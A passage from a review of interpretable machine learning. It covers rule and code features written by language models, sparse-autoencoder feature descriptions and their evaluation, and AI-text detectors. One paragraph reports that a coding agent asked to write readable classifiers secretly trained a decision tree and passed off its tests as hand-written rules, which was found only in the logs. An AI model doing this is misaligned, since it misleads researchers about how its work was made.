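On Fashion-MNIST, the best set of code features reached 88.51 percent accuracy, which compares well with the neural networks but is only slightly more than the 88.29 percent reached by a forest that used only the brightness of each pixel. On MNIST, the best set cut the error from 4.4 percent with raw pixels to 3.1 percent, but the networks' error was 1.3 percent or less. The other three sets of code features did worse than raw pixels on both tasks.

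D-ID3 gave the language models only the labels of the images at a leaf, such as "digit 0", so they had to propose distinguishing features without seeing the images. At a leaf where most of the images were 5s and 8s, the winning feature was a 30-line function that counts endpoints, which it defines as ink pixels with only one neighbouring ink pixel. Counting endpoints is sensible because an 8 is made of closed loops and a 5 has loose ends. However, where a stroke is two or three pixels wide, the pixels at its end have more than one neighbour. The count must therefore depend on the thickness of the writing as well as the shape of the digit, but the function's comment mentions only the shape.

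Code features may still be worth having when they don't improve accuracy. A test on the brightness of a single pixel means almost nothing to a reader, while "number of endpoints" is at least an idea that someone can question. Without a gain in accuracy, though, the case for code features depends on whether people can use them.

### A short list of weighted rules

Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, combined code features in a short list of rules written by a language model, rather than in a forest of 500 trees. A rule is a code feature with two values, yes and no. Their system, CLIPPER, copies its main loop from SLIPPER, a 1999 rule learner that finds rules by statistical search. The loop uses boosting, which means that for each new rule it gives more weight to the examples that earlier rules got wrong.

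Each training example has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Before the first rule, CLIPPER adjusts them so that the positive examples (say, customers who left a phone company) and the negative ones each have about half the total. It then repeats these steps:

1. Draw up to 100 examples, favouring those with large weights, and show them to the language model.
2. Ask for one rule that picks out a group of mostly positive examples.
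3. Run the rule on the whole training set. Its positive coverage, p, is the total weight of the positive examples that match it, and its negative coverage, q, is the same for the negative examples.
4. Keep the rule if √p − √q is large enough, and otherwise adjust the default, a constant that usually favours the negative answer.
5. Give the rule a weight, and change the weights of the examples it matched.

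The formula for the rule's weight is

α = ½ ln((p + ε) / (q + ε))

where ln is the natural logarithm and ε is a small number, 1 divided by twice the number of training examples, which prevents division by zero. Take a rule with a positive coverage of 0.30 and a negative coverage of 0.05. Without ε, its weight is half the logarithm of 6, or about 0.90. With 250 training examples ε is 0.002, and the weight is about 0.88.

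CLIPPER then divides the weight of each matched positive example by e^α and multiplies the weight of each matched negative example by e^α. Ignoring ε, e^α is √6, or about 2.45. The total weight of the matched positives falls from 0.30 to 0.12, and that of the matched negatives rises from 0.05 to 0.12. The rule is no better than chance under the new weights, so it would not help for the language model to propose it again.

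To classify a new case, CLIPPER starts with the default, adds the weights of all the rules that match the case, and predicts "positive" if the total is above zero. If 24 percent of the training examples are positive, the default starts at about −0.58. A person can check by hand that a case matching only the rule above would score 0.90 − 0.58 = 0.32, which is a positive prediction.

Kumar and colleagues print a rule from a task in which the model predicts who earns over $50,000 a year. Slightly simplified, it reads:

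```python
def covers(x):
    # High education, married, and consistent work hours
    if (x['marital-status'] == 'Married-civ-spouse'
            and x['education-num'] >= 13
            and x['hours-per-week'] >= 40
            and x['age'] >= 30):
        return True
```

An education number of 13 stands for a bachelor's degree. Anyone who reads the code will notice that the comment leaves out the last condition, an age of at least 30. But the code doesn't show how little evidence there was for that condition. The language model first tried the rule without it, and judging by the coverage figures for the two versions, adding it excluded only two of the 250 people. The final rule matched 17 of the 60 high earners and 6 of the other 190 people.

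### What CLIPPER's accuracy depends on

The next table gives the average error, in percent, for seven datasets on topics such as income, credit and re-arrest. In this version of CLIPPER, the language model could look up the coverage of a few candidate rules before choosing one. The last column gives the error of a language model that had to write the whole classifier in one go.

| Training examples | CLIPPER | SLIPPER | All at once |
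|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24.8 | 26.2 | 25.4 |
| 250 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 23.9 |
| 600 | 22.8 | 22.4 | 24.1 |
| 1,200 | 22.4 | 22.0 | 24.8 |
| 2,000 | 22.2 | 21.3 | 24.2 |

CLIPPER has lower error than SLIPPER when training data is scarce, but higher error when it is plentiful. If the prompt also includes the best single condition that SLIPPER's search found for each column, CLIPPER's error with 2,000 examples drops to 21.6 percent. The differences are larger on text. On five spam and sentiment tasks with 750 training examples, CLIPPER's error was 14.8 percent and SLIPPER's was 26.0 percent, though SLIPPER could only test whether individual words were present.

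Kumar and colleagues suspected that the language model was drawing on its knowledge of the world. To test this, they replaced the names of the datasets, columns, categories and outcomes with meaningless codes, so that "age" might become "a01", and left the numbers unchanged. With 250 examples, CLIPPER's average error on eight datasets rose from 22.7 to 23.8 percent. SLIPPER, which doesn't use names, had an error of 23.1 percent on the same datasets, so CLIPPER's advantage there came entirely from the names.

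That could reflect the language model's general knowledge, such as that people with degrees tend to earn more, or its memory of these datasets, which have been public for years. The test can't separate the two, but one other result favours general knowledge. On a set of economics abstracts whose labels appeared only after the language model's training ended, CLIPPER still had a lower error than SLIPPER, 6.9 percent against 8.4.

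This reliance on names both helps and hinders an auditor. Rules that a language model treats as plausible are likely to make sense to people too. But a shortcut can also look plausible, and a reviewer who shares the assumptions of the rule's author may approve it.

In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues asked general-purpose coding agents to write readable classifiers by studying the examples. In 10 of 24 runs, an agent using OpenAI's Sol model installed standard machine learning software instead. In one of those runs, it trained a decision tree and copied out the tree's tests as if-then rules. When the instructions explicitly ruled this out, Sol's average error rose from 20.7 to 22.9 percent. Kumar and colleagues discovered the copying from the logs, since nothing in the rules showed that they came from a trained model.

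### The cost of readability on tables

CLIPPER was compared mostly with other interpretable learners in these experiments, so the results don't measure how much accuracy people lose by insisting on a readable model. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026) addressed that question by comparing seven generalised additive models with seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets, in 68,500 runs.

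A generalised additive model draws a separate curve for each feature, reads off one number from each curve, and adds them up. People can inspect the curves one at a time. The price is that a feature's effect can't depend on the other features. The toy chess model used earlier to explain SHAP values breaks this rule, since a rook lead was worth 40 percentage points when White's king was safe and only 20 when it was exposed. An additive model fitted to the other three cases would predict 70 percent for a rook lead with an exposed king, when the right answer was 50. (Some versions allow a few pairs of features to interact, which would fix this.)

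Kruschel and colleagues concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data. This agrees with Rudin's experience with power grids and re-arrest, and is much broader evidence than a few individual projects. Like Rudin's examples, though, it is limited to tabular data. In chess and images, where someone has to invent the features, neural networks performed clearly better.

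The finding may also be out of date, because Kruschel and colleagues first released their results in September 2024. *Tabular Models Benchmark* (Kalelioğlu, 2026) compared 13 models, including newer neural networks pretrained on large numbers of tables, on 19 datasets. The best of these networks, LimiX-2, had an Elo rating of 1503, while the three models that combine many decision trees were rated between 527 and 673. A gap that size means LimiX-2 won almost every comparison, but Elo ratings reflect only wins and losses, so the margins may have been small. None of the 13 was an additive model, so it's unclear how far behind the readable models now are.

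Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, tested 16 kinds of readable model on 216 datasets. The Explainable Boosting Machine, a type of additive model, was consistently among the most accurate at predicting quantities. Most methods performed about equally well at choosing between two categories, so people can pick whichever of these they find easiest to read for that task.

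### How much there is to read

Billa and colleagues limited their decision trees to six levels because, they argue, deeper trees typically have hundreds or thousands of branching points and are hard to interpret. A six-level tree has at most 63 branching points, and each prediction passes through at most six of them. LeaPR uses 500 trees of up to 50 levels, so a single prediction can pass through up to 25,000 branching points.

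The features also take time to read. According to Poesia and Sampaio, a chess model can use up to 50,000 lines of generated code, or about 50 lines for each of 1,000 features. The median size of CLIPPER's rule sets ranged from 4.5 to 13.5 rules, depending on the version and the amount of training data. The printed rules are about seven lines long.

The times in this table are based on a guess that a careful reader gets through 300 lines of code an hour, because neither team timed anyone reading its code.

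| | LeaPR chess model | Typical CLIPPER rule set |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Up to 1,000 | About 5 to 14 |
| Lines of code | Up to 50,000 | About 30 to 100 |
| Time to read the code once | About 167 hours | About 6 to 20 minutes |
| How the features combine | 500 trees, up to 25,000 tests per prediction | Add the weights of the matching rules |

Reading the chess model's features would take a month at 40 hours a week. At any plausible reading speed, the reader would then know what every feature computes but not how the forest uses them. CLIPPER's rule sets can be long too. With 2,000 training examples, one version produced between 1 and 74 rules, and reading 74 would take nearly two hours. Kumar and colleagues also caution that a rule can contain several operations, so the number of rules doesn't measure how much effort they take to understand.

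An auditor with less than a month could read only the most important features, but duplicate features make importance rankings unreliable. Two of five example chess features that Poesia and Sampaio print from D-ID3 compute exactly the same material difference, though one comment describes it as the "material balance between both players" and the other as the total piece value for each player. When a forest can use either copy, the importance of material is split between them, so each looks less important than material is.

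Conversely, similar descriptions can belong to different features. Another of the five features measures "center control" by counting the pieces on the four central squares, whichever side they belong to. An F2 feature described as "center control" subtracts Black's control from White's, so its sign depends on which side has more control. Someone who relied on the comments would probably treat the two as the same feature.

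*SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026) addresses both the number of features and the duplicates among them. The system builds interpretable models that predict outcomes from DNA and RNA sequences, partly using code features that a language model writes. It cuts each model down to its ten most important features and retrains it. It also merges features that express the same idea, then checks whether each idea survives when the data changes, whether it predicts the outcome by itself, and whether the model gets worse without it.

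One task was to identify which stretches of mouse DNA are the first to regain a chemical mark associated with silenced genes. Given one such stretch and one other, the best ten-feature model would rank them correctly 87 percent of the time. Several models used some measure of how often the letter C is followed by G, and that feature alone ranked 84 percent of pairs correctly. Biologists already knew about the link, so the language model might have reproduced it from its training data. But when Saveliev and colleagues ran a related task without telling the language model which biological process was involved, the resulting models still used the same feature.

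Ten features were also enough to make Saveliev and colleagues' models competitive with a neural network trained on the same sequences. Chess may need more features. Poesia and Sampaio don't report how well their forests would play with only the ten best features, or with trees six levels deep. Testing this would show how much of their accuracy the forests keep when they are small enough for someone to read in an afternoon.

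## Measurements of how well learned features can be described

A code feature comes with its own definition, but researchers have to extract a learned feature from a network's activations before anyone can describe it. They most often extract it with a sparse autoencoder, and a language model usually writes the description. Several teams have tested what these descriptions and their scores reveal about the network.

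### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder takes the activations of one layer and computes a value for each of many features, replacing negative values with zero. The decoder assigns each feature a direction in the space of activations. It multiplies each direction by the feature's value and adds up the results to rebuild the original activations. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, define in essentially this way:

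loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

Here h is the activations, ĥ is the reconstruction, the z's are the feature values, and λ sets how heavily feature use is penalized. The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second keeps most features at zero. The formula assumes that every direction has length 1. Otherwise training could shrink the z's and lengthen the directions, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

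Suppose a layer has two neurons and the autoencoder has three features, with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). The activations are (3, 4) and λ is 0.1.

| Features in use | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| A at 3 and B at 4 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C at 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C at 4.95 | (2.97, 3.96) | 0.0025 | 0.495 | 0.4975 |

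Two combinations rebuild the activations perfectly, and the one with a single feature has the lower loss. The loss in the last row is lower still, because the penalty shrinks active features a little below their correct values. Some newer designs, such as TopK autoencoders, avoid this by dropping the penalty. TopK autoencoders keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring features and set the rest to zero.

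The encoder has to turn A off for this input even though the first neuron is at 3. Encoder weights of (1, −0.75) would turn it off, since 3 − 0.75 × 4 = 0. A feature's encoder weights, which determine when it is active, can differ a lot from its decoder direction, which determines what it adds.

Nothing in the loss measures whether the network itself works with C or with A and B. Training favours C because it is cheaper.

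Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in March 2024. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token (a word or part of a word), and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 percent of the variation in the activations. About 65 percent of the features in the largest autoencoder were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. One of its other features responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

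### Automatic descriptions and their scores

With so many features, researchers leave both the describing and the checking to language models. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, followed a typical procedure for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model:

1. Choose 200 of the autoencoder's 73,728 features at random, leaving out dead ones.
2. For each feature, collect up to 15 passages of text that activate it most strongly.
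3. Ask a language model to describe what the passages have in common.
4. Assemble a test set of 100 passages, of which 50 activate the feature to varying degrees and 50 are random passages that don't.
5. Give a second language model only the description, and ask it which passages activate the feature.

The description score is the share of correct answers, so guessing scores 0.5. Features from a fully trained autoencoder averaged 0.90. In a common variant called fuzzing, the language model receives passages with some words marked and predicts whether those words activate the feature.

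A description's score depends heavily on the choice of test passages. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that responds to two rare and unrelated things, mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles. If the test passages are drawn at random from ordinary text, probably none of them activates the feature, and a description that mentions only Socrates gets a perfect score. A balanced test set, with 50 activating and 50 non-activating passages, is better but can still give an incomplete description a high score. If 25 of the activating passages are about Los Angeles, the same description scores 0.75, although it misses half of what the feature responds to.

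A yes-or-no test also does not measure how strongly a feature is active. Zhang and Wang instead gave a language model three passages and asked it to rank them by the feature's activation, a task that random guessing gets right one time in six. They tested features from more than 600 autoencoders and grouped them by their average share of the total activation. The language model ranked the passages correctly 61.8 percent of the time for the quarter of features with the largest shares, compared with 64.1 percent for the rest. The gap is small and did not appear in two of the seven designs. It is still unfavorable for an auditor, who most needs good descriptions of the features that account for most of the activation.

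### Descriptions that are too broad, and descriptions that many features share

A description can be too broad and still score well, because random passages are easy to rule out. Suppose a feature responds to knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, and its description is "chess". All 50 activating passages are about chess and hardly any of the 50 random ones are, so the score is close to 1. If the random passages were replaced with other passages about chess, the score would fall to about 0.5. The description of Lin and colleagues' feature for checkmate threats was also too broad.

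McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, credits Ma and colleagues with the remedy of testing descriptions on similar passages that don't activate the feature. McCann addresses a different problem, which is that even an accurate description may fit many features, so an auditor can't tell which one it refers to.

McCann reanalysed 722 features that experts had labelled by hand in two language models. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82 percent of the features shared a label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 features in different layers and components. On average, someone who knew a feature's label would still be about as uncertain which feature it was as if choosing among seven equally likely ones.

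The experts often knew more than their labels conveyed. Their notes on the "plural nouns" features say that one is active in algebra and another in several languages, for example. McCann expects labels written by language models to overlap even more, but did not test this. The sample may also exaggerate the problem, since nearly all the most common labels concern grammatical number or gender, and features from such a narrow range are likely to overlap. (The totals are slightly uncertain too, because McCann's counts for the two models add up to 747 and the paper mentions only one duplicate.)

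Ordinary description scores can't reveal this overlap, because "plural nouns" may predict each of the 101 features well when they are scored separately. McCann proposes comparing each feature with others that are active on similar texts. The tester picks one passage that activates only the first feature and one that activates only the second, then asks a language model which passage better fits the first feature's description. A description that fits both features equally well scores 0.5. The test would take roughly 32 times as many language model calls as an ordinary score, and McCann has not yet run it.

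Comments on code features also overlap, as with the two chess features described as "center control". An auditor can compare two functions with the same comment line by line, but comparing two learned features with the same label requires looking at their activations on many texts.

### One concept, several features

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, built a tool for checking descriptions and had three interpretability researchers use it on 16,384 features from Gemma 2 9B. One researcher compared two features that looked fine separately. The first was active on words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state". The second was active only on "state". Anyone who used the first feature to find words beginning with "sta" would therefore miss a very common one.

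Absorption occurs when a specific feature takes over some of a general feature's cases. The sparsity penalty encourages this. In the numerical example, feature A stands for "begins with 'sta'", B for everything else about the word "state", and C for the whole word. Representing "state" as A and B incurs a penalty of 0.7, while representing it as C incurs a penalty of 0.5. Training therefore tends to turn A off for this word, even though "state" begins with "sta". As Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, an inactive feature doesn't show that the information is missing. Disabling the specific feature can also remove more than its description suggests, because that feature also carries the general property.

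Splitting occurs when several features share one concept. This is often harmless because the parts are also meaningful concepts. Zhang and Wang describe a less obvious case in Pythia-160M, another small language model, involving two features. One was active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". In a sample, the first was active on 316 tokens and the second on 57, but both were active on only 7. Yet their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

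Zhang and Wang added each of the two features' directions to the model's activations in places where neither feature was active. Both additions raised the model's score for "aim" as the next word in most of the 18 prompts, and by similar amounts. Descriptions based on the texts that activate these features would make them seem unrelated, although they have much the same effect on this output. If an auditor disabled one, the other could still produce that effect.

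It is unclear how common such cases are. Zhang and Wang found that 21.5 percent of feature pairs with similar decoder directions were active in largely separate places. In another 15.3 percent, one feature was active mostly where the other was. The researchers who used Kim and colleagues' tool judged between 18 and 57 of the 16,384 features to be arbitrary splits, but they probably missed many, because they had found fewer than half of such features in a sample that one of the tool's developers later labelled more carefully.

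### Features that change with the training data or the wording

If a feature is really part of a network, a second autoencoder trained on the same layer should find it again. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares the features of autoencoders trained on different amounts of data with those of an autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens. The table shows results for one autoencoder design on Gemma 2 2B. A feature has a counterpart if its encoder weights and its decoder direction both match the same feature in the 500-million-token autoencoder. A close match also requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both.

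| Training tokens | Features with a counterpart | Features with a close match |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

Features matched across two autoencoders do not necessarily represent the same thing. In one pair with middling similarity, the first feature's description was about medical topics and the second's was about mathematical expressions and code. Description scores did not rise consistently with more data and were sometimes higher with less. Two autoencoders can therefore produce well-described features that are mostly different.

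Ghosh and colleagues varied the data. They also cite earlier work by Paulo and Belrose, who found that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially different features. Gerasimov and colleagues later found that the features that change with the starting point contribute little to the reconstruction, which makes the problem less serious.

Another run of LeaPR would also produce different code features, but each forest computes its output from its own features. An autoencoder describes a network that stays the same from one run to the next, so when two runs produce different features, an auditor has to ask which set, if either, the network uses.

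Rewording a text can also change which features are active. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, paraphrased passages and checked whether the features active on the original stayed active. They used TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, an older language model. In a small autoencoder, rare features (those active on 0.5 to 5 percent of tokens) stayed active 65.0 percent of the time. In a larger one, with four times as many features and more allowed to be active at once, rare features stayed active 58.5 percent of the time. Common features stayed active at least 95 percent of the time in both.

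The number of features allowed to be active explained most of the decline. Raising it from 32 to 128 reduced the figure for rare features from 64.5 to 49.7 percent, while the reconstruction improved. When more features can be active, the lowest-scoring active ones score only slightly higher than those just below the cutoff, so a small change in wording can swap them. Features closest to the cutoff turned off after 94.1 percent of paraphrases, and those farthest from it after 0.6 percent. Huang and colleagues note that some of these changes are legitimate, because a feature that responds to a particular word should turn off when a paraphrase removes that word.

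### Scores that random features also reach

A high description score would be good evidence that a feature had learned a concept if features that could not have learned much scored badly. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by keeping parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. In one version they fixed the decoder directions, and in another they fixed the encoder weights. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

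The soft-frozen autoencoder had an average description score of 0.88, against 0.90 for the fully trained one. Some of its descriptions were fairly abstract, such as words for kindness and other positive traits. Completely freezing parts of the autoencoder did more harm. With a random encoder, only about 30 percent of features scored above 0.7. In another design, the share of variation explained by the reconstruction fell from 85 percent to 79 percent with a soft-frozen decoder, and to about 60 percent with a completely frozen decoder or encoder.

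"Soft-frozen" directions are less random than the name suggests. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions there are almost at right angles. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can therefore still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with nearly any target. The near-tie shows that description scores don't separate well-placed directions from roughly placed ones, so it is not evidence that random directions are as good as learned ones.

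Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 features in a space of 100 dimensions and mixed about 20 into each example. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four autoencoder designs explained 71 percent of the variation. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

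In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the resulting activations. In the larger models, features from the random networks had fuzzing scores similar to those from the trained networks. In the smallest, features from the trained networks scored higher.

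A network with random weights has learned nothing, but it still produces similar activations each time it receives the same word, so features that respond to a single word are easy to find and describe. Heap and colleagues removed this regularity by giving each occurrence of a word a new random code, and the scores fell almost to chance.

Trained and random networks had different features even when their scores were similar. Most features in random networks responded to one word or a few, while features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment on chess, in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Both teams say their results are evidence against the scores, not against sparse autoencoders in general.

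### Editing a feature to see whether the model uses it

To test whether the output depends on a feature, researchers change the feature's value and watch what happens. The obvious way is to replace the model's activations with an edited reconstruction, but this also removes everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. With up to 35 percent of the variation missing, as in Claude 3 Sonnet, that loss could change the output by itself. Lamsiyah and colleagues give a formula that avoids the problem:

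h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

Here z holds the original feature values, z′ the edited ones, and D the decoder directions. The formula adds only the difference that the edit makes, so if z′ equals z, the activations don't change.

Suppose the activations are (4, 4) and only feature C is active, at 5. Its direction is (0.6, 0.8), so the reconstruction is (3, 4) and the error is (1, 0). A researcher wants to reduce C to 2. Replacing the activations with the edited reconstruction gives 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). The formula instead gives (4, 4) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6), which keeps the error, so any difference in the model's behaviour comes from the change in C.

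Even a clean edit can mislead by producing the predicted output through a route that the model doesn't normally use, as in the earlier example of a model that adds its second and third numbers. Testing the numbers separately exposes the mistake. Copying only the first or only the second number from input A to input B changes nothing, while copying only the third reproduces A's output exactly. In a real network, a researcher may not know which parts to test separately.

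An edit may also push the activations into a state that never occurs in normal use. Useful controls include edits of the same size in random directions, replacement values taken from real inputs, and measurements of outputs that should not change.

Korznikov and colleagues' random versions also did fairly well at editing. In one test, they tried to make a language model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score for this kind of edit averages how often the target fact changes and how well other facts are preserved. The fully trained autoencoder scored between 0.72 and 0.74, the soft-frozen one as high as 0.78, and those with a fixed random part between 0.57 and 0.63. Successful editing shows that a set of features gives some control over the model, but not that the model itself uses those features.

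### A ladder of evidence

Lamsiyah and colleagues set out how much support different findings give to four kinds of claim about a feature. The table paraphrases their scheme.

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description is true | It fits a few chosen passages that activate the feature | It predicts activity on new passages, both active and inactive | It also holds up against near misses and counterexamples, and separates the feature from similar ones |
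| The feature predicts or diagnoses something | It correlates with the outcome in the training data | It predicts new data, compared with a relevant baseline | It works in new settings, against rivals with the same information, after checks for leaks and misleading correlations |
| The feature is part of the model's mechanism | It is active when the behaviour occurs, or an uncontrolled edit changes the behaviour | A targeted edit has the predicted effect | The effect survives controls for reconstruction error, changes in the input's meaning and tests of other pathways |
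| The feature can control a task | A few selected examples work | Results improve on a baseline, with other abilities checked | It beats other methods in a fair comparison, with tests of robustness, side effects and how long the effect lasts |

The usual description score is only moderate evidence for the first claim, because the passages where the feature is inactive are chosen at random. McCann's proposed comparison between similar features would be stronger evidence.

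Reading a code feature can settle much of the first row. It can also settle part of the third, since anyone can list the tests in a decision tree that use the feature. The second row is no easier for code, as the example of the function that counts green pixels shows.

### How long people would need

Kim and colleagues say a sparse autoencoder typically has 16,384 to 262,144 features. Their three researchers took 0.47 to 1.08 minutes per judgement, so a minute per feature is a reasonable guess.

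| Features | Time at one minute each | At 40 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 273 hours | About 7 weeks |
| 262,144 | 4,369 hours | About 2 years |
| 33,554,432 (the largest for Claude 3 Sonnet) | 559,241 hours | About 270 years |

These figures cover one layer of one model, and they are probably too low, because many features needed more than one judgement. The estimate for reading LeaPR's chess model was 167 hours for up to 1,000 features, or about ten minutes each. Reading a code feature takes longer, but the reader then knows what it computes, whereas a minute with a learned feature gives the researcher an opinion about whether its description fits some examples.

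Those opinions were not very reliable. The researchers' labels scored 0.60 to 0.65 against the more careful labels, where 1 is perfect agreement. Each researcher fully judged only about 100 features, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. The extended labels scored 0.23 to 0.29, so the tool's totals, such as about half of all features being well explained, are rough estimates.

Description scores alone would have missed most of the noisy features, which are those activated by passages with nothing in common. A rule based only on score thresholds correctly identified 10 percent of these features as noisy and passed 58 percent as well explained. The researchers, with the classifier's help, identified 67 to 87 percent.

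### What defenders of sparse autoencoders reply

One reply is that many of these faults come from particular designs and can be fixed. Huang and colleagues added a training objective that keeps a passage's active features ranked above their closest competitors when the wording changes. With this objective, the share of rare features that survive a paraphrase rose by 8.83 percentage points, and reconstruction changed little. TopK's better performance on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data also suggests that design matters. In a simpler version of that test, where all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them.

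TopK had an advantage there, because the researchers set it to keep 20 features active, which matched the true average. Nobody knows the right number for a real language model. The earlier experiment with 128 known features showed that recovery can collapse when an autoencoder keeps too many features active. Korznikov and colleagues propose testing future designs against their random versions, because clearly beating them would be better evidence that a design finds real features.

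Defenders can also point to features that are hard to explain as responses to single words. Templeton and colleagues trained their autoencoders only on text, yet the Golden Gate Bridge feature was also active on pictures of the bridge. Other features responded to the same concept in several languages, or to both insecure code and discussions of insecure code. A random network would be very unlikely to make these connections. However, Templeton and colleagues chose the clearest examples for close study, so these show that such features exist but not that most features are like them. They also acknowledge having no rigorous way to tell whether their features capture what the model computes.

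The other main reply is that sparse autoencoders are most useful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for. Peng and colleagues argue this in a 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. When researchers already know the concept, simpler methods often work better. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss one comparison of methods for controlling which language a model answers in. A direction calculated directly from the activations scored 84.5, and one built from autoencoder features scored 42.3, although the two methods used different layers. But researchers have to name a concept before they can calculate a direction for it from the activations or fit a probe like those for AlphaZero.

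A description can be less accurate if an auditor only uses it to decide what to test. If a feature's label suggests that a hospital model responds to the brand of an X-ray machine, the auditor can collect images from different machines and test the model directly. A wrong label wastes some of the auditor's time, but it doesn't put a false finding in the audit. A missing feature is more serious, because nothing prompts the auditor to look for it. In the tests on artificial data, autoencoders recovered rare features worst.

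## Detecting AI-written text with both kinds of feature

Teachers, journal editors and conference organisers use software to judge whether a person or a language model wrote a text. A wrong verdict can lower a student's grade, so people have good reason to ask what it was based on. Researchers have built detectors from learned features and from features written as code, sometimes on the same texts, so this task comes closest to a direct comparison of the two.

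### Three detectors trained on the same texts

In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of detector on about 610,000 English texts from COLING, a collection of human writing and output from about 40 language models.

One was Gemma 2 2B, which they fine-tuned (trained further) to label texts as human or AI. It outputs only the label, without reasons.

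Another detector used gram2vec, a program that measures writing style. *Gram2Vec* (Zeng, Sclafani and Rambow, 2024) describes an early version. The program counts features such as punctuation marks, function words like "the" and "of", and pairs of neighbouring parts of speech. The version that Dugan and colleagues used has over 930 features, and a linear classifier gives each one a weight.

The last kind used learned features, which they prepared in five steps:

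1. Run sparse autoencoders on Gemma's activations at four layers, with 16,384 features per layer.
2. Ask a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to describe each feature.
3. Score each description, and discard features that score 0.7 or less.
4. For each text, record the highest value that each remaining feature reaches anywhere in it.
5. Train a linear classifier on those values, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero.

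To score a description, they sorted texts into groups by how strongly the feature was active and asked the language model to guess each text's group from the description. The score is the rank correlation between the guesses and the actual groups, which ranges from −1 to 1, so a 0.7 here can't be compared with the description scores reported earlier, which were shares of correct answers.

The classifier computes

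s = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

and converts s into a probability that the text is AI-written, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). The z's are the feature values, the w's are weights and b is a constant. For one peer review written by Llama, another language model, the features pointing towards AI added up to 3.71, with the word "thorough" contributing the most. Those pointing towards a human author added up to −0.43, and b was −0.37. The total is 2.91, or a probability of 95 percent.

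An auditor can read each feature's contribution directly from this sum, without the approximations that SHAP values usually need. Roughly 40 to 110 features contribute to a typical COLING verdict, depending on the version. The classifier replaces the fine-tuned network instead of explaining it, so Rudin's objection to surrogates doesn't apply. The descriptions of the features may still be wrong.

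### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar text

Dugan and colleagues built three versions of the detector with learned features. Two used the original Gemma, one with ready-made autoencoders and the other with autoencoders trained further on the COLING texts. The third used Gemma fine-tuned for this task.

The table gives F1 scores, which combine the percentage of AI-written texts that a detector catches with the percentage of the texts it flags that are AI-written. A detector with 90 percent on one and 80 percent on the other has an F1 of about 85. The familiar texts come from the same pool as the training data. The two unfamiliar COLING sets contain texts from 5 and 14 generators, and RAID, a separate collection, contains texts from 11.

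| Detector | Familiar | COLING, 5 generators | COLING, 14 generators | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gram2vec, linear classifier | 77.9 | 73.1 | 72.0 | 73.5 |
| Fine-tuned Gemma | 98.0 | 86.8 | 75.2 | 89.3 |
| Learned features, original Gemma, ready-made autoencoders | 89.4 | 88.6 | 80.9 | 89.8 |
| Learned features, original Gemma, retrained autoencoders | 91.0 | 94.2 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| Learned features, fine-tuned Gemma | 96.8 | 84.8 | 75.4 | 93.2 |

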